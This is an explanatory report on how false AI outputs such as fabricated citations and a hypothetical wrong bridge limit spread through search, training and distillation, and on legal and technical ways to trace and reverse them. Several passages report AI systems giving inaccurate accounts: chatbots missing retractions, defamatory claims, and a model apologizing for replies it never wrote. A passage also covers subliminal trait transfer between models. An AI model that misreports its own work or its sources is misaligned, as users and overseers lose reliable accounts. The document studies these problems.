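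Some authors who left out the retraction may have known about it. Still, publicity seems to make a large difference to how often citations acknowledge a retraction. Hsiao and Schneider list earlier studies, including one of Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism. From 2011 to 2018, after the paper's full retraction, 72 percent of citations to it acknowledged the retraction. The share was 38 percent for one retracted COVID-19 paper, 47.5 percent for a pair of others, and 1 percent for 54 little-known papers on a radiology method.

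A retraction may also come late. In April 2026, Springer Nature retracted an analysis claiming that ChatGPT improves students' learning. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education* (2026), people had cited the analysis heavily in the eleven months since it was published.

Claims can also spread to papers that don't cite the original source. Hsiao and Schneider discuss a case study of a retracted paper, in which 35 later papers described its methods or results. Another 161 papers cited those 35, and 23 of the 161 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it directly. A reader who checked every reference in one of those 23 papers for a retraction notice would not have found this retraction.

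When a paper is retracted, the journal can put a notice on the paper's own page, where readers who follow a citation may see it. The trade publication Lab Manager reports that PubMed displays retractions clearly but many other sites do not. A fabricated reference has no such page and no publisher to write a notice. Williamson can deny that he wrote the paper, but he can't retract it because he never published it.

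The correction has to go into the citing papers instead. For "Education governance and datafication", that could mean 43 separate corrections, by journals whose editors may not know about the problem. These papers share only the Google Scholar record, and Tay suggests that Google consider adding warnings to such records. Topaz's team wants databases that track unreliable research to add a category for fabricated references, and indexing services to flag the affected papers. This resembles what Westlaw does with court opinions that discuss false citations. A list of known fakes would help less, because the next model may produce the same title with a different journal and year.

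### Retracting the paper or correcting it

Editors and researchers disagree about what should happen to a paper that contains a fabricated reference. Retraction Watch reports that Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former medical journal editors who wrote a commentary on the Lancet audit, favour retraction because authors are responsible for everything in their papers and because retractions might make other authors check their references. Resnik replies that the response should depend on the reference's role in the paper. Topaz agrees. He would retract a paper if the fabricated references were central to its conclusions, but he thinks correction is more proportionate for one or two incidental ones. In his data, 91 percent of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references.

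Resnik and Hosseini distinguish review articles, where the cited works are themselves the evidence, from most other papers, where citations give credit or background and the findings rest on an experiment or a calculation. They imagine a review of a drug's side effects in which 5 of 100 articles mention a particular reaction, and none of the five exists. Without those five references, the review would lose that finding. They argue that such a case could count as research misconduct under American federal rules if the author used an AI tool and didn't check its output, since the author would have recklessly fabricated data. In Topaz's audit, the rate of fabricated references was 57 percent higher in review articles than in other papers.

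In other papers, a fabricated reference may support a true claim. Suppose an article on road safety says that overloaded lorries damage bridges and cites a study that does not exist. The claim is true, and the author can easily replace the fake study with a real one without changing any conclusion. Retracting the whole article would withdraw the true claim along with any sound measurements.

The case for retraction is stronger if the fabricated reference is a sign of other problems in the paper. An author who cites a nonexistent study cannot have read it, and may have been equally careless with the data. One commenter on the Retraction Watch article claimed to have no trust in any such paper. The risk of wider carelessness is a good reason for an editor to examine the rest of the paper, but the editor can then base the decision on what the examination finds. Retracting every affected paper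 would make sense mainly as a deterrent, and penalties aimed at authors could deter them without withdrawing sound results. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* (2026) mentions one such penalty, arXiv's threat of a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked model output.

Journals' practice so far falls between the two positions. *PLOS ONE* retracted a study in which 18 of 76 references were fabricated. PLOS, its publisher, does not automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent. Taylor & Francis returns manuscripts with suspect references to their authors, and usually rejects those with more than a small proportion of suspect references.

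Some journals make what Resnik and Hosseini call *stealth corrections*, changing a published paper without telling anyone. Future readers see the corrected version, but someone who already copied the fabricated reference isn't told that it was removed. The same problem arises when a developer edits a model without telling people who used the earlier version.

An author who has to replace a fabricated reference may also pick a real paper that doesn't support the claim. This is already a common error. An analysis cited by Resnik and Hosseini found that almost 17 percent of the statements medical papers attribute to their sources are inaccurate, about half of them seriously. Software can easily check whether a paper exists, but is much worse at checking whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it. An editor handling a correction therefore needs to ask whether the new reference is real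 and what evidence there is for the claim.

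## Can a false claim return to the corrected model or reach other models?

Suppose the developer has corrected the model, and it now gives the bridge's limit as 20 tonnes. By then the haulage firm has put its route plan online, and a local news site has quoted the false 40-tonne limit. The corrected model could find one of those pages in a search and repeat the figure, or the developer could include the pages in the training data for the next version. Other companies' models could pick up the figure in the same two ways, or learn it directly from the old model if somebody trains them on its answers. Data that never states the figure could also mislead a model. If the authority grants permits to heavy lorries because of the 40-tonne figure, a model trained on the permit register may infer that the bridge is strong.

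There is good evidence that false claims reach other models through search, and decent evidence that they do so when one model is trained on another's outputs. No study described below traced a model's false output back into the same model after the model was corrected.

### Finding the claim in a search

Daniel Griffin, an information scientist, posted two false chatbot answers about the computer scientist Claude Shannon on his blog as examples of misinformation, with a disclaimer that they were untrue. According to TechSpot's *AI hallucinations and can influence search results and other AI*, several chatbots, including Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard, then presented the same falsehoods as fact. The disclaimer was on the page they used, but it may not have helped because search systems often pass a model only a short passage of a page.

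As a test, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly linked to computer screens. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that ChatGPT might then suggest it to someone with sore, itchy eyes. Since the team made up the name, any chatbot that uses it must have got it from them, directly or indirectly. But the answer alone wouldn't show whether the chatbot found the disease in a search or learned about it in training.

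Retracted papers allow a more systematic test because the correction is public and dated. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave three chatbots the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked which study had reached each one.

| Chatbot | Answers based on a retracted paper | Answers that recognized the retraction | Answers with an invented reference |
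|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

(The article's text also gives Grok 3's first figure as 53, but the rest of its analysis uses 69.) The models were asked for the retracted papers, so their mistake was leaving out the retraction, not finding the papers. DeepSeek used a retracted paper only once because it invented references instead, not because it was cautious. All three models date from early 2025 or before, so these rates are weak evidence about current chatbots.

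Newer results are somewhat better but still poor. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, they asked each tool to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarize the paper, say whether it had been retracted, and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers right for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools built for researchers never got all five right. Under the strict marking, calling a paper "controversial" instead of retracted counted as wrong. But a user who asked only about the topic would often have got no warning, because the overviews and lists included between 2 and 8 of the 15 papers, depending on the tool, without mentioning the retraction.

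Vague warnings may not help much. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes chatbots that in April classified papers as retracted or not, but by July called some "worth double-checking". One of the researchers considered such hedging useless in practice.

The research tool Consensus shows that better data can reduce the problem. The AI Incident Database includes a report of a test in which Consensus cited 18 retracted papers without noting the retractions. The company then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources to its search, and in August Consensus cited only five of the same papers. This change corrected the search index without changing the model's weights. It worked because lists of retracted papers already exist, but nobody keeps a similar list of pages that repeat a chatbot's mistake about a bridge.

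### Passing on a claim without endorsing it

A model may find pages that it or another model wrote. *Recirculation* is the reuse of model-written text as input to later model writing. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) tested how recirculation affects a false claim.

Liu chose 12 facts and changed one detail in each. For example, NASA held a briefing about Mars in Washington in 2015, and the false version placed it in Houston. Four recent models, one each from the GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families, then wrote short articles for a general audience, using only the material they received. For each fact, each model played two writers over five rounds. Every writer received six items with the false version and two with the true one, plus some shared background. From the third round on, Liu compared writers who also received the two articles from the previous round with writers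 who received outside material of the same length instead.

Each condition produced 96 articles in the final round. The intervals in the table show how much the differences vary when Liu resamples the 12 facts.

| Articles that | Outside material | Recirculated articles | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained the complete false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.29 (2.08 to 13.54) |
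| Contained it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 | +4.17 (−4.17 to 11.46) |
| Endorsed it | 22 | 14 | −8.33 (−22.92 to 6.25) |
| Explicitly rejected it | 15 | 18 | +3.12 (−3.12 to 10.42) |
| Adopted the true version | 25 | 22 | −3.12 (−9.38 to 3.12) |

More articles contained the false claim when the writers reread their own community's work, but fewer presented it as true. Only the interval for the increase excludes zero, so the decrease could be due to the choice of facts.

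The NASA briefing shows how a claim can spread even as fewer articles endorse it. One article reported that "Most community posts place the event in Houston", and added that others placed it in Washington. This accurately summarized what the writer had received and took no side, but it gave the next writer the details needed to repeat the false version, along with the impression that most people accept it. With recirculation, the number of final articles that mentioned Houston without rejecting it rose from 6 to 8 out of 8, and the number that endorsed it fell from 2 to 0.

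This seems to conflict with Dutta and colleagues' finding that models repeated a false answer much less often when the conversation history presented it as an unverified quotation. The results probably differ because the tasks did. Dutta's models had to choose an answer to a question, while Liu's had to write up the available accounts, where it is natural to include a disputed one. Cautious wording may therefore protect a planner who asks for the bridge's limit, but not one who asks for a summary of what people have written about the bridge.

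Liu also tested whether deleting the false detail from earlier articles would keep the false claim out of later ones. In the Houston article, "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location", and nothing else changed. Two of the models then wrote the next articles from either the original or the edited versions. Across the 12 facts, the false claim appeared without being rejected in 35 of 48 articles written from the originals and 36 of 48 written from the edited versions. When Liu repeated the test, the count was 36 for both. Over the two runs combined, the rate was 1.04 percentage points lower when the detail was kept than when it was deleted, with an interval for the difference from −3.12 to 0.

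The models could still get the detail from the outside items. After the edit, GLM again wrote that most community posts placed the briefing in Houston. The test probably also understates the effect of deletion, because Liu could remove a detail under its rules from only 28 of the 60 articles in the full set. The others were the same in both conditions. Deletion did work with GLM for a quotation in a separate set of three facts. In both runs, the false version appeared in both articles when the detail stayed in and in neither when it was removed.

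The experiment's main limitation is that the material supplied from outside contained three false items for every true one. Even without recirculation, 85 of the 96 articles contained the false claim, which left little room for an increase. A claim that appears on only two of fifty web pages might disappear under the same conditions. Results also varied widely by model. Kimi produced six of the seven additional articles with the false claim, and DeepSeek endorsed the false version more often with recirculation rather than less.

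GLM, one of the four writers, also did the main labelling. Qwen labelled the final articles independently, and Liu checked samples. Qwen's counts were lower but changed in the same directions, rising from 79 to 84 for the complete claim and falling from 19 to 9 for endorsement. The experiment is good evidence that models pass on disputed claims they have read. It did not test whether a model's own error returns to it, because Liu wrote the false versions and never corrected a model.

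### Learning the claim from published text

A corrected model that finds the 40 in one search may still answer correctly next time if the new search brings up a better page. If the 40 enters the next version's training data, it may influence answers even when the model doesn't search. In experiments with false capitals, Tian and Rizoiu showed that models learn false statements from training text, though in far larger amounts than a few web pages would supply.

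Evidence from retracted papers suggests that models often learn very little from corrections, even when they are trained on web data that may include them. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models had no web access, but their training data extended at least nine months past that date. GPT OSS 120B recognized 29 of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B recognized 25 and DeepSeek R1 70B recognized 19, so they wrongly classified between 82 and 88 percent of the papers as not retracted. When they did recognize a retraction, they usually gave wrong details about the reason.

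The models had learned something about retractions. All three recognized the same 14 retracted papers, when fewer than one would be expected by chance, and they rarely labeled a valid paper as retracted. They may also have learned more than their answers showed. Many wrong answers cited the lack of any sign of a retraction in the supplied text, as if the question concerned only that text, so a different prompt might have got better results.

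Thelwall did not test whether the models repeated the papers' claims, but an earlier test of ChatGPT did. According to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, ChatGPT treated claims from retracted articles as likely true, partly true or consistent with research almost two-thirds of the time, and called them false 1 percent of the time. Some of those claims may be true, since a journal can retract a paper with a correct conclusion, but a rate as low as 1 percent suggests that the retractions hardly affected the answers.

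These retracted papers are close to a best case for a correction, because journals published the retractions and news outlets reported on many of them. A developer who quietly edits a model's weights publishes no correction for the next model to learn from, and the pages with the 40 stay online. Training on those pages could plausibly undo the correction, but nobody has shown this happening to a particular false output, and the tests of retracted papers concern human errors.

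### From a teacher model to its student

Developers often train a small model, the *student*, to imitate a larger one, the *teacher*. Through this process, called *distillation*, a false claim can pass from teacher to student without appearing on the web. In the simplest version, the student trains on text the teacher wrote. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word.

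Whether specific facts get through depends on how the developer measures the mismatch. Write T(x) for the probability the teacher gives to a word x, and S(x) for the student's. The two common measures are

forward: Σ T(x) log(T(x)/S(x))

reverse: Σ S(x) log(S(x)/T(x))

The forward measure weights each word by the teacher's probability, so it penalises the student heavily for missing an answer the teacher favours. The reverse measure weights each word by the student's probability, so an answer the student almost never gives has little weight, and training does little to make that answer more likely.

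Suppose an uncorrected teacher gives "40" a probability of 0.99 and "20" a probability of 0.01, while the student gives "40" 0.001 and "20" 0.999. Training adjusts the scores that the student converts into its probabilities. With the forward measure, the first push on the score for "40" is 0.989, the difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities for that answer. With the reverse measure, it is about 0.0115, roughly 86 times weaker.

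Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, measured the effect with facts the student could not have guessed. They made tables that matched each pair of digits with a random third digit, and taught five tables only to the teacher. After distillation with the reverse measure, a Qwen student with 4 billion weights answered 11 percent of the questions about those tables correctly, and a Gemma student with 2 billion answered 33 percent. With the forward measure, the scores were 54 and 94 percent. The scores were almost the same whether the student or the teacher had written the text.

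They also ran the reverse test, using 809 real questions about recent events. The teacher answered 85 percent correctly, but the student's accuracy fell from 11 percent to just under 10 percent. This method is widely used to improve models' reasoning, but it appears to transfer individual facts poorly, whether they are true or false.

The forward result is the best evidence that a specific claim can pass from one model to another. The table entries were arbitrary, and the calculation doesn't depend on whether an answer is true, so a false bridge limit should pass as easily as a true one. But the training questions used the new tables directly, so a student that never sees a question about the bridge may not learn its limit. The students had also learned nothing about those tables beforehand, and a student that already gives the right limit may be harder to mislead.

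A student model sometimes also drops its teacher's errors. *The Oracle and The Prism* (2025) trained a small model to explain recommendations using explanations from a larger one. The larger model had wrongly associated *Back to the Future* with *The Wizard of Oz*, but the student often gave a more cautious and correct explanation. These are selected cases, so they show that a student can drop errors but not how often.

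A student may also pick up its teacher's habits without copying any particular claim. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) suggests that a teacher's tendency to guess confidently can pass to its student, which might then invent a limit for the bridge that its teacher never gave.

In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up something from a teacher model's text that has no apparent connection to that text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the standard experiment, in which a teacher told to love cats continues number sequences, and a student trained on the results comes to favour cats too. The effect is most consistent when both come from the same original model, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that they need not share starting weights, training data, size or design. These experiments concern preferences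 and other traits, and don't show that a factual claim, such as a bridge's weight limit, could pass to another model through lists of numbers.

### Records that earlier predictions have changed

In the fourth route, a later model learns from events that an earlier model's output changed, rather than from the output's text. Hospitals use predictive models trained on medical records to identify patients at risk. If a model warns that a patient's kidneys may fail, and doctors prevent it, the record shows alarming test results followed by a good outcome. A model that later trains on such records may underestimate how dangerous those results are.

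Vaid and colleagues (2023) used data from 130,000 critical care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston to simulate what happens to models when doctors act on their predictions. According to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, retraining a model after doctors had acted on its predictions could improve it at first but then make it worse. Other models also got worse. For example, if one model helps doctors prevent sepsis, it also prevents deaths that would have followed, which distorts the data for a later model that predicts death.

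The first model's predictions can cause this even when they are correct. If a prediction is false, the records may also appear to confirm it. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a treatment won't help certain patients. If their doctors therefore withhold it and the patients get worse, the outcome matches the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses models that harm patients while remaining accurate, so checking their accuracy would not expose the harm.

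This problem has also come up outside simulations. Scotland's health service uses a score called SPARRA to estimate people's risk of an emergency hospital admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, which describes the fourth version of the score, notes that family doctors could already see the third version's scores and might act on them, which could affect the new version.

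Correcting text does not help here, because the records are accurate. The permit register correctly lists a permit for a 32-tonne lorry, just as the patient's file correctly lists the outcome. A model trained on the register would reasonably infer the wrong weight limit for the bridge from true entries. No study has traced a chatbot's false answer through this process, but the hospital simulation makes it plausible wherever officials act on such answers and developers train on the resulting records.

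### How to tell that a claim has come back

If the corrected model outputs 40 again next year, its old answer may have returned to it, but there are other explanations. The correction may only have suppressed the 40, and later training may have weakened that suppression. The model may have independently generated the same figure again, as models apparently did with many versions of Williamson's nonexistent paper. Or both answers may come from an old county page that nobody has corrected.

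To rule these out, the developer would need a dated record of the first answer and a search showing that nobody had published the claim earlier. Tests after the correction would also have to show that the 40 was gone from answers to related questions, not just the obvious one. A distinctive claim helps, because a round number like 40 is easier to come up with independently than a name like bixonimania.

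The developer would then have to remove the suspected source and see whether the answer changes.

| Route | Best evidence so far | Test for a return to the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Chatbots repeated other chatbots' errors from a blog | Ask many times with and without the page in the search results |
| Training on published text | Models learned false capitals from heavy doses of false text | Train two copies, one without the pages that repeat the answer |
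| Teacher to student | Students learned arbitrary facts from their teachers | Train the new version with and without the old version's answers about the bridge |
| Changed records | Acting on predictions harmed later models in a simulation | Retrain without the permits that relied on the 40 |

A developer that logs its searches could run the first test in an afternoon. The other three require training a model at least twice. Few developers would do that for one wrong number, although they could use small models. Because training is partly random, a difference between two single runs could be chance, so each version would need several runs.

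Griffin's blog comes closest to a documented case of a false claim returning to a corrected model, because chatbots produced the false answers and the page that spread them is known. But it shows the errors reaching other chatbots, not returning to a model that someone had corrected.

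## What would it take to find and reverse the effects?

To reverse the effects of the 40-tonne answer, somebody would have to find every reply that contained it, identify who received those replies, and tell them. The recipients would then have to mark or replace their copies and reopen any decisions based on them. Somebody would also have to pay for any damage that can't be undone. Often nobody kept the records needed for these steps, and different organizations hold the ones that exist.

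### Finding the answers and the people who received them

The search would begin with the developer's *output logs*, which are stored records of what the model wrote and when. Searching them for the bridge's name and "40" would find the planner's chat but miss a reply such as "yes, your lorry can cross", which gives no number. This could be a common problem, since the false answers about bushfire arrests often lacked the original number.

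A broader search finds more of the false replies but also raises more false alarms. Suppose the developer has logged 100 million replies, and 1,000 of them gave the false limit in some form. Another AI model reads them all, recognizes 95 percent of the false ones and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest. It finds 950 false replies and flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 9 percent of the notices would go to people who need them. If the developer first narrows the search to the 20,000 replies that mention the bridge or its road, the same error rate produces about two false alarms. But the narrower search misses people who described the bridge without naming it, for example as "the bridge after the mill".

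If the planner was logged in, the developer probably has the planner's email address. If the planner used another company's app, built on the developer's model, the developer may know only that company and would have to ask it to pass on the notice. If the haulage firm runs a downloaded copy of the model on its own server, the developer has no log.

People who received a false output sometimes identify themselves. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that clients of Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. There was no such lawsuit. The company's executives then found the claim in text generated by Google's Gemini at the top of the search results. The company learned of the claim because clients explained why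 they had cancelled, but it would have had no way to identify someone who read the claim and never called.

### Notifying people and reopening decisions

A useful notice would identify the chat that contained the error, give the correct limit and its source, and include a warning that any work based on the answer needs checking. The planner would then need a *provenance record*, which shows where a claim came from and which later work used it. This could be as simple as a note in the route plan with the date of the chat and a link to it. Without one, a search of the firm's files for "40 tonnes" will also return bridges that really can carry 40 tonnes.

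| Step | Record needed | How the bridge example could get stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the replies | The developer's output logs | The developer has already deleted them |
| Find the recipients | Accounts, or another company's customer list | The planner used an app without logging in |
| Notify them | A current address | The planner has changed jobs |
| Mark or replace copies | Provenance records at the firm | The route plan does not mention the chatbot |
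| Reopen the decision | The authority's reasons | The register lists the permit but not the evidence for it |
| Compensate | Evidence linking the answer to the loss | Nobody inspected the bridge before the crossing |

Small losses at each step add up. If each of the first five steps worked for 80 percent of the cases that reached it, authorities would reopen about a third of the decisions they should (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Making any one of those steps perfect would raise the share only to 41 percent. These rates are invented, but the example suggests that better output logs alone would not help much.

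A reopened decision may also still stand. The authority might have had an engineer's survey as well as the route plan, and a dependency graph would show whether the survey independently supported the permit. Without such a record, an official has to reconstruct the reasons from memory or assess the application again.

### What the logs cost in privacy

A log that can identify the planner can also identify people who asked about an illness, a divorce or a debt. The developer would have to keep all of these conversations to notify the few people who received a particular false answer. A thief or a curious employee could then read the private ones, and a court could order the developer to hand them over.

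Deleting logs sooner reduces this risk but makes notification harder. Suppose the model gives the false limit at a steady rate for 90 days before anyone reports it, and the developer deletes logs after 30 days. The developer can then find only a third of the replies, and the ones it misses are the oldest, which people have had the most time to act on.

One alternative is to keep the chat history on the user's device. The developer would publish a list of corrected answers, and the planner's app would check the saved chats against it, so the developer would not need to learn who had asked about the bridge. But the app would have to recognize reworded versions of the claim, and it could not help a planner who had deleted the chat. The method is also unsuitable for false accusations, because the published list would show the accusation and the person's name to people who had never heard it.

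The best compromise probably depends on the product. The case for long-term logs is stronger for a tool used by engineers or doctors, where one wrong number can injure someone, than for a general chatbot. Users of such a tool also usually work for an organization that can keep the log, so the developer does not have to.

### Restoring a file and recalling an email

Software can automatically reverse some effects of work done by an AI *agent* (a program that uses a model to take actions). Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed a system for this in *GoEX*. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code before it runs. Waiting to judge the result is only safe if the user can undo the action or the possible damage is limited.

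Their system can undo a change to a database in two ways. It can hold the change open until the user approves it, and restore the previous state if the user doesn't. This makes undoing reliable but slows the database down. Or the language model can write a second command that reverses the first, which the system tests on a small mock-up of the database. Other users don't have to wait, but the reversal may be wrong. For files, the system can use Git, a program that stores earlier versions, though Git tracks only the folder where someone has set it up.

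Reverse commands can be hard to write correctly. For example, a command that undoes sending messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, must specify how many messages to delete. GoEX records which reversals worked, so the model should make each mistake at most once. A developer who needs a guarantee that the agent's actions can be reversed can instead list the reversible actions in advance and allow the agent to take only those.

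An agent can undo the deletion of an email if it saved a copy first, but it can't unsend an email once a short time has passed. For actions that can't be undone, Patil and colleagues propose *damage confinement*, such as letting the agent read email but not send it. Their paper mainly describes a design, so it gives little evidence of how often reversals succeed in practice.

When an agent can't restore the old state, it may still be able to make up for the change. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed this for long database jobs that kept shorter ones waiting. They split a long job, which they called a *saga*, into separate transactions. The system guarantees that either all of them finish or it runs *compensating transactions* to amend the ones that did. If T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the steps and C₁, C₂ and C₃ their compensations, a saga abandoned after the third step runs

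T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

Suppose an agent writes the route plan (T₁), applies for the permit (T₂) and emails a customer a delivery date (T₃). To compensate, it sends a second email withdrawing the date (C₃), withdraws the application (C₂) and restores the previous plan (C₁). The route plan is now as it was, but the customer has received two emails and may already have hired people to unload the lorry. If the authority has already granted the permit, withdrawing the application will not be enough, and the agent will have to ask the authority to revoke the permit.

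A false output also does not start this process by itself. A system can compensate automatically when a step fails, but here the agent wrote the plan, submitted the application and sent the email without any error message. Somebody still has to discover that the limit was wrong and tell the system to compensate.

The agent would then have to find everything it did with the wrong figure. Patil and colleagues suggest attaching a transaction ID to an agent's actions, so that a system can trace them and possibly roll them back. One ID on the plan, the application and the email would provide most of the provenance record that the human planner lacked. But it would help little at the roads authority unless the authority's software stored the ID with the permit.

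### Correcting and erasing personal data

European data protection law requires notifying people who received incorrect information, but only if the information is about a person. Under Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can have inaccurate data about themselves corrected without undue delay. Article 17 lets them have data erased on certain grounds, for example if a company processed it unlawfully. Exceptions apply, including for freedom of expression and legal claims.

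Under Article 19, a company that corrects or erases personal data must also notify everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person concerned asks who the recipients were, the company must tell them. None of this helps the planner, because a bridge's weight limit is not personal data.

The articles are hard to apply to a language model. A saved chat that includes a false claim about a named person contains inaccurate personal data that a company can find and erase. It is much less clear what correcting the weights would involve, since no single weight stores the claim. A user who received the claim seems to be a recipient in the ordinary sense of the word, but the developer could argue that searching millions of chats for reworded versions would take disproportionate effort. That argument is weaker when the accusation is serious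 and the person's name is rare, because the search is then more important and easier.

These problems arose when Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The Vienna-based digital rights organization noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority that OpenAI had breached the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. OpenAI had answered Holmen's own complaint with a standard reply.

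By then OpenAI had released a model that could search the web, and noyb accepted that this might make the false story less likely to recur. But the original conversation still existed. The complaint asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and train the model further to give accurate answers about Holmen. One heading also asks for notice to "all the recipients of the output", but the paragraph under it requests only a temporary limit on processing his data. Holmen is the only recipient the complaint identifies. If anyone else received the story, probably only OpenAI's logs would show it.

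If asked to correct the model, OpenAI might answer as it did in an earlier case. According to heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, noyb complained in 2024 about a wrong date of birth, and OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data but could block certain prompts, which would suppress the error without removing it.

The Holmen complaint under the GDPR is still pending, according to noyb's case page, and the Irish data protection authority has taken the lead. In the complaint, noyb had argued that the Norwegian authority should handle the case because OpenAI's Irish office had no real power over ChatGPT. The complaint has not yet led to an order to correct or erase anything or to notify anyone.

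### Suing over a false statement

Defamation law concerns harm to reputation, so a claim usually depends on what readers of the false statement did or believed. This worked against the radio host Mark Walters in *Walters v. OpenAI*. When Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, it falsely stated that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Riehl was suspicious and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented.

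A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and his experience of its errors. It also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, and rejected the argument that releasing a model known to make mistakes is negligent in itself. Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damage. The ABA Journal reports that the court also denied him punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, because he had not asked for a correction or retraction.

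The ruling therefore offers little guidance for someone a false output has actually harmed. Eric Goldman's blog calls the case terrible and warns against reading much into it, but notes that this kind of lawsuit is pointless if disclaimers are enough to defeat it. A client who cancels a contract because of an AI answer has plainly believed the answer, even if it came with a disclaimer.

Wolf River's lawsuit against Google is a better test for that reason. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that the company is seeking over $100 million and that a federal court sent the case back to a Minnesota state court in January 2026. If Wolf River wins, damages could replace lost income, but they would not correct the false claim for the people who had read it. Before suing, the company tried Google's correction tools without success.

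In October 2025 the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google for $15 million over claims by its AI products, including false accusations of sexual assault. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports Google's response that Starbuck's claims mostly concerned errors in Bard, its earlier chatbot, that it had "addressed in 2023". The ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* reports that Starbuck's complaint alleges he repeatedly asked Google for help and the falsehoods got worse.

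In July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's request to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). The judge called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law", Claims Journal (2026) reports. The decision does not establish that Starbuck's allegations are true, but it means that Google's claim to have fixed Bard was not enough to end the lawsuit at this stage.

In May 2026 a regional court in Munich went further and held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, because it considered them Google's own content rather than search results (LG München I, 2026). An overview had wrongly linked a publishing house to subscription scams, as Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court reasoned that the overviews use their own words and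 contain claims found in no source, and that victims would have no remedy if the law treated overviews like search results.

The court issued an interim injunction that forbids Google to repeat the claims and threatens fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. This is a stronger incentive to correct the system than a complaint form. But the injunction covers only future repetition, and a customer who read the overview before it was issued will not learn that the overview was wrong just because Google stops repeating the claims.

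### Compensation for injury and damage

If the bridge collapses and injures somebody, product liability law may be more useful than data protection or defamation law. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), makes manufacturers pay for certain damage caused by defective products, even if nobody can show they were careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and some damage to property and data. Only people, not companies or public authorities, can claim in their own right.

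| Loss in the bridge example | Could the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The driver's injury | Yes |
| A resident's private car under the bridge | Yes |
| The haulage firm's lorry | No, because the firm uses it only for business |
| The county's bridge | No, because the county is not a natural person |
| The firm's lost contract | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The driver would still have to show that the AI system was defective and caused the injury. The developer could cite the directive's preamble, under which information is not a product, and argue that a wrong weight limit is information, like an error in an e-book. The driver could reply that, under the same preamble, AI systems are products and software can cause damage when it runs. Both arguments are plausible, and courts will probably have to decide whether a model's wrong answer counts as information or as a defect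 in the product.

The directive also distinguishes between mistakes by the injured person and by others. A court could reduce the compensation if the driver negligently ignored the 20-tonne sign, but the planner's failure to check the limit should not reduce the developer's liability to the driver. This matters for false outputs because someone other than the injured person could often have caught the error before it led to the injury.

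The new rules won't help people whom current models have already harmed. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, they apply only to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products. People can also bring claims under other national laws, which may cover some of the financial losses that the new directive leaves out.

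### What the model itself can do

A model can help with the reversal if it still has the earlier conversation or access to the files. Suppose the planner's agent discovers that the limit is 20 tonnes. It could tell the planner that it used the wrong limit in the route plan and the permit application, and that it has corrected the plan but the application is still wrong. If it can withdraw the application, it should ask the planner whether to do so. Saying only "I've fixed the problem" would be dangerous, because the planner might not call the authority.

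The model should list the affected work from logs or files where it can, rather than reconstructing the list from the conversation. GPT-5.2 once apologized for replies it had not written, so an agent's confident account of its own mistakes may also be wrong.

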